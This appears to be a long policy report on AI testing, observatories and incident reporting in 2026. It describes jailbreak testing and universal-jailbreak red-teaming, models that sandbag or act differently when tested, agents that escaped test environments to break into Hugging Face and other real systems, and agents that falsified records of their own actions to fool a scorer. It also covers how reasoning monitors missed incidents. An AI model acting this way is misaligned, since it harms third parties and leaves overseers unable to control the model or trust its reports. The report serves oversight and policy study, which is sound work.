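Testers check safeguards separately from capabilities because a highly capable model can still be hard to misuse. One way is to count how often the model refuses. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with requests for forbidden hacking help that used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's rules. The model refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but about one request in 12 still worked, and an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI was also testing its own product with requests it had selected. However, the refusal rate doesn't measure all of the protection, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and has the model refuse more kinds of request from users it considers high-risk.

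AISI has measured how long its own specialists take to break a model's safeguards, which is more informative about what a determined attacker could do. The specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules. In AISI's first two years of testing, the time they needed rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

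If finding a universal jailbreak took several hours of expert work, that would deter most casual users but not a well-organised criminal group, and once one person has found one, others can copy it. A company that wants to release a model with a dangerous capability therefore also needs a way to detect new jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

### Testing what a model tends to do

Some tendencies are easy to define, such as whether an AI system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. RealityTest, a benchmark that AISI released in June 2026, measures this in five languages, in both text and speech, and draws on how real users ask the question. Testers can score the responses fairly easily because they know the true answer.

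It is much harder to test whether a model would deceive its developers or act against them when it had something to gain. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But Cotra points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether training improved the model's behaviour or only its benchmark scores.

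If tests before release might miss a bad tendency, developers need to catch it later. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for AISI in December that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

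### What a failed test means

Ten failures in ten attempts at a dangerous task are weak evidence that a model cannot do it.

Call the model's true success rate *p*. The chance that it fails one attempt is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it fails ten independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^10. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

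The true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 26%. An attacker using a model with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. After 50 straight failures the limit falls to about 6%, and getting it below 1% takes 299. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 299 attempts would cost about $50,000. An institute could pay that for a few important tests, but probably not for every task and every new version of a model.

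The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers used the model well. If a badly written prompt caused all ten failures, 40 more attempts with the same prompt would probably fail too. The limit would then fall to 6%, but the testers still wouldn't know what the model could do with a better prompt. More attempts reduce uncertainty from chance, but fixing poor prompting requires better elicitation.

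Small numbers of attempts also make improvements hard to judge. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in spring 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives about a 37% chance of a gap that large between two equally good versions, so these scores alone can't show that the later version was better. It probably was, because it also solved Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done.

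Testers can learn more from a failure if they record how far the model got. In The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, a model that regularly reaches step 28 is a more urgent concern than one that stops at step 3, even if neither finishes. AISI recommends these partial scores because they give some warning before a model crosses a threshold.

Irregular's evaluators did not see GPT-6 Astra succeed against fully hardened targets. In AISI's later tests, the same model got through the hardened range every time. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, since evaluators can mean different things by "hardened" and AISI's setup error helped the models. But it would have been wrong to treat the earlier result as proof of a fixed limit.

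OpenAI was more careful in its early assessment of Astra. It did not treat incomplete evidence as a sign that the model was safe, and wrote that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. This is a sensible rule for a release decision, provided the company still follows it when it wants to release the model. For a similar reason, AISI does not certify systems as safe. In its early account of its methods, it considered the science not mature enough.

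### The limits of testing and how testers respond

Weak elicitation can make a test understate what a model can do. In its early account of its methods, AISI acknowledged that it was far from being able to claim it had found the most a motivated person could get out of a model. After release, thousands of users will try prompts and tools that the testers never thought of. AISI therefore puts more effort into the risks that worry it most and presents its results as minimum estimates. A minimum estimate works well when a model shows a dangerous capability, but it gives a government very little reassurance when the model doesn't.

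**Models that recognise tests.** A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only when tested, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Testers can make their tasks more realistic. They can also keep their questions out of training data, and AISI has asked companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests.

Another response is to check what a model believes about its situation. AISI's researchers did this in their study of the July incident by questioning Mythos 5 directly, and its answers let them rule out the most comforting explanation, that the model thought everything was a game. But a model might answer such questions falsely, and no one has a reliable way to rule that out.

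Testing windows are short because a company about to launch a product does not want to wait months for results. AISI's early plan was to start with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Worrying results would lead to one or two weeks of tests with more human involvement and then, if necessary, several weeks of expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. The 30 days the American executive order allows would probably run out before the deepest tests were finished.

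AISI prepares as much as it can before a model arrives. Its staff design the tests, get them approved and draft the report, leaving space for the results. Writing down the method first makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier model that closely resembles the one the company will release, but it has no agreed way to decide how similar the two models must be.

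When models improve quickly, a test that takes months to build, as Zero Energy did, may be too easy by the time it is ready. Longer tasks also take up more of the testing window. A typical GPT-6 Astra run lasted almost two days, and testers can run several attempts at once but cannot easily shorten each one.

Companies keep changing their products after testing, and outsiders can make a model more capable by building better scaffolding. AISI proposed testing again after any significant change, and when outsiders discover new ways to use a model or get round its safeguards. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported that AISI published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

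Companies do some of this retesting themselves. OpenAI, for example, checks whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing still work on its models. These checks can show that an old vulnerability has not returned, but they provide much less evidence about new ones. A public report on a model therefore needs to identify the version and safeguards that the institute tested, and readers should trust it less as the product changes.

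A company's own staff may use a model for months before an institute sees it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Some models may never be released, and a government would learn about them only if the company chose to tell it.

OpenAI ran an alignment evaluation on GPT-6 Astra that could block internal use, and it monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning. On 16 November 2026, it also signed agreements for four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models during training and internal use.

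Apollo planned to put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

This arrangement addresses the problem better than another test just before launch, because the assessors can look at training data, earlier versions and monitoring records. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The arrangement still depends on OpenAI's consent.

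### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham about where AI development was heading. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

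They were worried mainly because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Inc. Russia gives some of the figures they cited. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

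If this continues, models may produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to use AI to supervise AI, and mistakes the supervising AI missed could affect the next generation of models. AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter on 30 November, warns that faster progress could also outpace the ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards. Testing would then fall further behind as governments' need for it grew.

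The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They did not know when progress would speed up or by how much, and said that too little computing power, a shortage of new training data, and models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results could slow it down. Much of their evidence came from the companies' internal estimates. Anthropic had not yet recorded any case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

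These doubts weaken the forecast much more than they weaken the statement about safety techniques. A company would need evidence to show that existing techniques will work on much stronger models, and the directors said there was none. That holds whether those models arrive in 2027 or much later. The directors also could not tell Burnham that the techniques will fail, so he had to decide how to act without good evidence either way.

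The directors also told Burnham that developers currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own limits. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on how companies monitor their most advanced models, what they disclose about automated research and how they manage the risks.

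## How observatories track the whole field

AISI's letter to Burnham warned about a trend, which nobody can see by testing one model. To track trends, AI observatories collect comparable evidence on many models over several years. They mostly work from outside the companies that hold the best evidence.

### The 2023 proposals

In July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, proposed a single global body to track AI. It would keep a standard database of AI incidents and a register of the systems with the largest effects, judged by how many people they reach, for how long, and what is at stake. It would pool scattered figures on spending and use, run working groups on subjects such as jobs and health care, and offer governments model laws. It would also publish an annual report on the state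 of AI, with predictions for the next two or three years.

They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988 to give governments scientific information for climate policy. Member governments, universities and scientific bodies would nominate the experts, and scientists would do most of the work. The new body would have to move much faster than the IPCC, so it would make quick assessments and take contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens.

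They thought governments could agree on monitoring before they agreed on rules, because governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand and because countries that want very different rules can still use the same facts. China was then proposing to ban AI content that undermined state power, while the authors expected the United States to want as much freedom as possible. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version that Mulgan, Malone and colleagues wrote for MIT Sloan, calls the observatory "the most feasible step". It leaves out the model laws, which makes the proposal easier for governments with opposing views to accept.

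The comparison with climate is weakest on access. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without permission, but many important facts about frontier AI are known only inside a few companies. The longer proposal included rewards for whistleblowers and rules for access to models to address this. Requiring companies to give access to their models is already a form of regulation, so governments would have to agree on at least one rule before this part of the observatory could work.

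The same month, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), on what a national government should monitor. The paper compares the task to compiling inflation statistics, which turn thousands of prices into a number that ministers can use. It suggests collecting information about the inputs to AI systems (such as data, chips and energy), basic facts about each model and its developer, and records of how the developer tested it. Governments would also track what happens once systems are in use, including user numbers and accidents, and side effects such as pollution.

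The institute surveyed existing trackers and found weaknesses in their sources. Some relied on news reports or crowdsourced forecasts, and those that followed computing power depended on what companies chose to publish. OpenAI, for example, had just declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training compute. A government could fill such gaps by law. The institute suggested that developers report in a standard way, that cloud companies help collect the information, and that the government ask laboratories to tell it when they begin a large training run.

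### Who does which part of the job

Mulgan and colleagues thought the greatest risk was that efforts would be unconnected. That had roughly happened by December 2026, when at least six bodies were each doing part of the work.

| Body | What goes in | Who decides the content | What comes out, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Policy Observatory | National policies and public data | OECD staff, working with member governments | A policy database and charts, updated continually |
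| International AI Safety Report | Published research | An independent chair and expert writers | A full report about once a year, with shorter updates |
| UN scientific panel | Research, company disclosures and outside investigations | 40 experts | An annual report, plus briefs on particular subjects |
| AISI | Its own tests, some on unreleased models | AISI | Trends reports from time to time |
| Epoch AI | Published figures, test scores and its own estimates | Epoch AI's staff | Datasets and an index, updated as models appear |
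| METR | Timed tasks and some internal company data | METR's staff, though companies can redact secrets | Measurements and investigations, several times a year |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its AI observatory in 2020. Its database covers AI policies from almost 70 countries. An official drafting a law can look up what other governments have tried, but nothing in the database would help them decide whether a new model is safe to release.

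The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Participating governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. The report relies on AISI for its secretariat but is editorially independent of the institute.

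Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and confirmed its 40 members in February 2026. According to SpaceDaily, the panel aims to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that the UN neither reviews nor approves the AI panel's findings. The panel can therefore publish quickly and bluntly, but no government has endorsed its conclusions.

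The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The UN (2026) called the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. That description is generous, because the International AI Safety Report had already appeared twice, though it concentrates on risks. The panel's next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

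The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish shorter briefs. Its first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and surroundings that allowed it. The panel found that all three had come together. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and offered decision-makers options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power rather than recommendations.

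Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and had neglected ordinary legal liability. They have a point about emphasis, because the panel said the immediate lesson was the neglect of basic cybersecurity but called the way companies train agents the graver concern. This emphasis matters for policy because liability gives a company a reason to secure its test network but does not give its engineers a way to train an agent that won't try to escape.

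Tucker and colleagues also complained that the panel was opaque. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Such ties would damage the panel more than they would a regulator, because the panel's only power comes from people's trust in it. They would not make the brief's findings wrong, though, and readers can check much of the evidence in the companies' own disclosures.

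AISI's trends reports, which cover subjects such as how well safeguards hold up, have better data because they draw on the institute's own tests. Epoch AI and METR, both private research groups, produce most of the numbers people quote about the speed of AI progress.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Observers like it as a measure because big training runs need large numbers of chips, which are hard to hide, and because for years models trained with more compute were usually more capable. When a company does not publish the figure, Epoch AI estimates it from the available clues.

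GPT-4 shows how such an estimate works. Leaked data suggested that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Taking 95 days, that is about 2.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 of the relevant operations per second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reached a third of their top speed:

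2.1 × 10^11 × 3.1 × 10^14 × 1/3 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

If they reached half, the estimate would be about 3 × 10^25, and at a quarter it would be 1.6 × 10^25. So different reasonable guesses about efficiency can change the estimate by a factor of two, even when the number of chips and the length of the run are known.

Companies now disclose even less, and outsiders' estimates have become less accurate. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models. The company had trained most of its 2026 releases, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

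If developers can advance the frontier without larger training runs, even a perfect record of compute would miss much of the progress, which is a bigger problem for the measure than a few bad estimates. An earlier sign of this was Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor.

It also affects laws that cover models based on compute. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25, which it expects would cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. Anthropic is fairly believable on this point because it is arguing for heavier regulation of itself. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, investors like to hear that a company trains efficiently, and outsiders can't check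 the figure.

### Combined capability scores

Observatories also track progress by measuring what finished models can do. Any single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) soon stops being useful, because once the best models score 98% there is little room left to tell them apart. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test.

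The index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores, using an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. When capability is far above the difficulty, even a big gain barely changes the score, so the estimate of the model's capability depends mostly on harder benchmarks. Two models released years apart can be compared as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

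The index's units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't "15% better" than one that scores 130. The index also has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that developers may let test questions into their training data, by accident or on purpose, and that benchmarks reveal little about effects on society. Combining 40 tests does not help much if developers are optimising for all of them.

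### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures a model's time horizon. Its researchers find out how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to the model. They fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

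A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and an employer would often need far more reliability, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace a worker for three days. METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check, while real jobs often involve unclear instructions and colleagues who change their minds. The measure is getting harder to maintain as well. Measuring a 27-hour horizon requires tasks longer than 27 hours, and METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

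### The lag of open models

Observatories also estimate how far models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones. They do this by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's level of ability. AISI's figure of four to seven months for hacking came from such a comparison. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh reports that Epoch AI found a general lag of four months in 2026. He argues that open developers catch up quickly because they can train on the output of closed models.

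This number is probably the most useful one for decisions about release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in late August 2026. If AISI's range holds, an open model with similar hacking ability would arrive between the end of 2026 and the spring of 2027, so network operators can estimate how long they have to prepare.

But the lag depends on what the leaders do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models, are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans' lead. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might therefore slow down too instead of soon overtaking them.

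The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If task horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, the leading models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as models six months behind can. At the 3.6-month doubling rate, the tasks are 3.2 times as long. Comparisons with released models leave out any models the leading companies are using privately.

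### The dispute over perplexity

All these measures come from outside the companies or from finished models. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which companies calculate during development. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for comparing models by this measure.

A language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test data, the company's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and a recent model had a loss of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from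 37% to 47%.

OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a perplexity of around 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 without knowing what they will be. He therefore wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and to stop at each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not set a first limit or a date. Reuters found that he had not specified the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

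Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, which Pachocki had already admitted. Companies use different test data, and they also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi raised the concern that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

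Anthropic's chief science officer made a more damaging objection on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But loss covers only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. It does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

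| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the number. He added that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developers didn't want.

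OpenAI can fairly reply that Pachocki proposed perplexity alongside other measurements, and that recent jumps in ability came with better pretraining. A company also knows the loss before it starts reinforcement learning, so loss is a good early warning. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be. But the table shows that loss can't be the only limit. Kaplan would combine capability scores with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

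### How quickly evidence goes out of date

Observatories publish at very different speeds, and when AI is progressing quickly, speed can matter more than careful measurement. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, a measurement that is *t* months old understates the current horizon by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6).

| Age of the evidence | Understatement if horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 7 months |
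|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

If an annual report stops collecting evidence three months before publication, its figures are already too low by a factor of 1.8 on the day it comes out. Just before the next edition, the evidence is 15 months old and the figures are too low by a factor of about 18. A minister relying on the report may think models can handle a one-day task when the models being regulated can handle a two-week one.

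The calculation assumes that the trend continues, and it applies to task length, not danger. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long isn't ten times as likely to cause a disaster. Some findings also age slowly. The UN panel's explanation of how training can produce unintended goals will probably still be useful in a year, while its capability figures will not. A slow publisher can help by giving the rate of change and the date of each measurement, so that readers can adjust the figures themselves.

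### Have observatories changed any decisions?

There is no clear case so far of a company delaying or restricting a model because of an observatory's finding. On the day the UN panel published its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed both. The brief probably didn't cause the declaration, because diplomats rarely negotiate a 22-country text in a day.

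Anthropic invited METR to study internal data and interview staff, and on 5 November 2026 METR reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the findings with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against the policy. If a company has committed to act at a threshold, an outside measurement can at least force it to explain why it is continuing, though the company still decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

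Observatories have had more success in supplying the measures used in the debate. Kaplan used a version of Epoch AI's index to argue that perplexity was a bad limit, and he proposed such scores as part of the alternative. If companies or governments agree on limits, they will probably define them in units that an observatory invented.

### Independence and access

METR's study also showed how much outsiders miss. With public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that adding unreleased models made this argument hard to maintain. METR's estimate was still wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, but nobody could have made it without Anthropic's data.

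In return, Anthropic controlled what the public saw. METR said the company had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where they would most like to see the evidence. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. This is a serious argument, though it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect.

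An observatory that stays outside avoids this bargain. Bollinger and colleagues argue that researchers can already detect some dangerous behaviour from public traces, without any company's cooperation. They consider steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable reform, but concede that many of the most revealing records, such as logs of what a model did, are private. Independent funding lets researchers publish what they like about the evidence they have, but it doesn't give them access to those logs.

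A legal duty to report would help with both problems, which is why, in 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted governments to use their powers. Officials could receive sensitive figures in confidence and publish totals or trends, much as statistical offices do with company accounts. Under such a duty, they would have known how much compute Anthropic was using as it trained each model. Instead, everyone had to wait until December 2026, when McCandlish decided the question had become important enough to justify the commercial cost of answering it.

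## How serious incidents come to light

A serious incident is a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system that a law or agreement requires someone to report. The best-known incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own tests, where customers and journalists could not see them. Before a government can act on such an event, somebody has to notice it, recognise that it is serious and tell the right authority. Somebody also has to warn other possible victims and eventually tell the public what happened. In 2026 reports stalled at each of these steps.

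### The break-ins of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. California sued the company over it in November. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test set-up connected them to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

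The Australian case began in June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

| Incident | Event (2026) | Discovery | Disclosure | Investigation from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | METR and Redwood Research, published 26 August |
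| Three Claude incidents | Before late July | Anthropic's review in July | 30 July | METR, agreed by 9 September |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | 9 September | Part of the same METR investigation |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's own tests | July | AISI, after a security alert | 4 August | AISI's study, published 23 October |
| OpenAI agent at the Australian portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September, the public on 24 September | Government taskforce and forensic investigation |

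### Noticing an incident and recognising it

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

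A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to open a security incident. They took the affected software offline and told its maker about a flaw. They restarted the evaluations on 7 July, but by the next day agents were back on the internet.

The monitoring had worked, at least in part, but the people responding treated the problem as a software fault and missed what the agents' behaviour meant. The leaders of the July response did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The response needed both security staff, who normally look for intruders, and alignment researchers, who study how models behave. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

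The company also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate with hindsight, and this kind of monitor can fail. When Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors on the records of its own incidents, they missed the worst one because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the surroundings as simulated.

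Some serious incidents go unnoticed at first. The Australian government's systems did not detect the June breach, and OpenAI found it only in a later review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. The company then searched 481 million and found nothing else as bad. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't speed up discovery and could discourage a company from looking hard.

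### What the law requires

Three laws set reporting duties for frontier developers. Their other requirements, such as publishing safety plans, are a separate matter.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same as California | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
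| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An annual report by the office | No regular publication of reports |

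California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds, all of which involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also includes a fourth kind, which requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

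The EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Its deadline is vague, but the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, makes it specific. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved, and they are supposed to report a likely link without waiting for proof.

The public cannot get California's incident reports through records requests, and the versions that legislators and the governor see may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The annual summary will contain only anonymised totals (McGuireWoods, 2025). Californians will therefore learn whether anyone filed a report on the 2026 break-ins only if the state or a company chooses to disclose it.

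### What these duties would have changed

If all three duties had applied in summer 2026, they would probably have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI told the public the day after it linked its agents to the breach, sooner than any of the deadlines required. The breach also caused no known deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so California's first three categories would not cover it.

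The fourth category is arguable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and had done so on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. The test was designed to bring out hacking, so the exclusion for tests designed to bring out deception might not apply. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could deny that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

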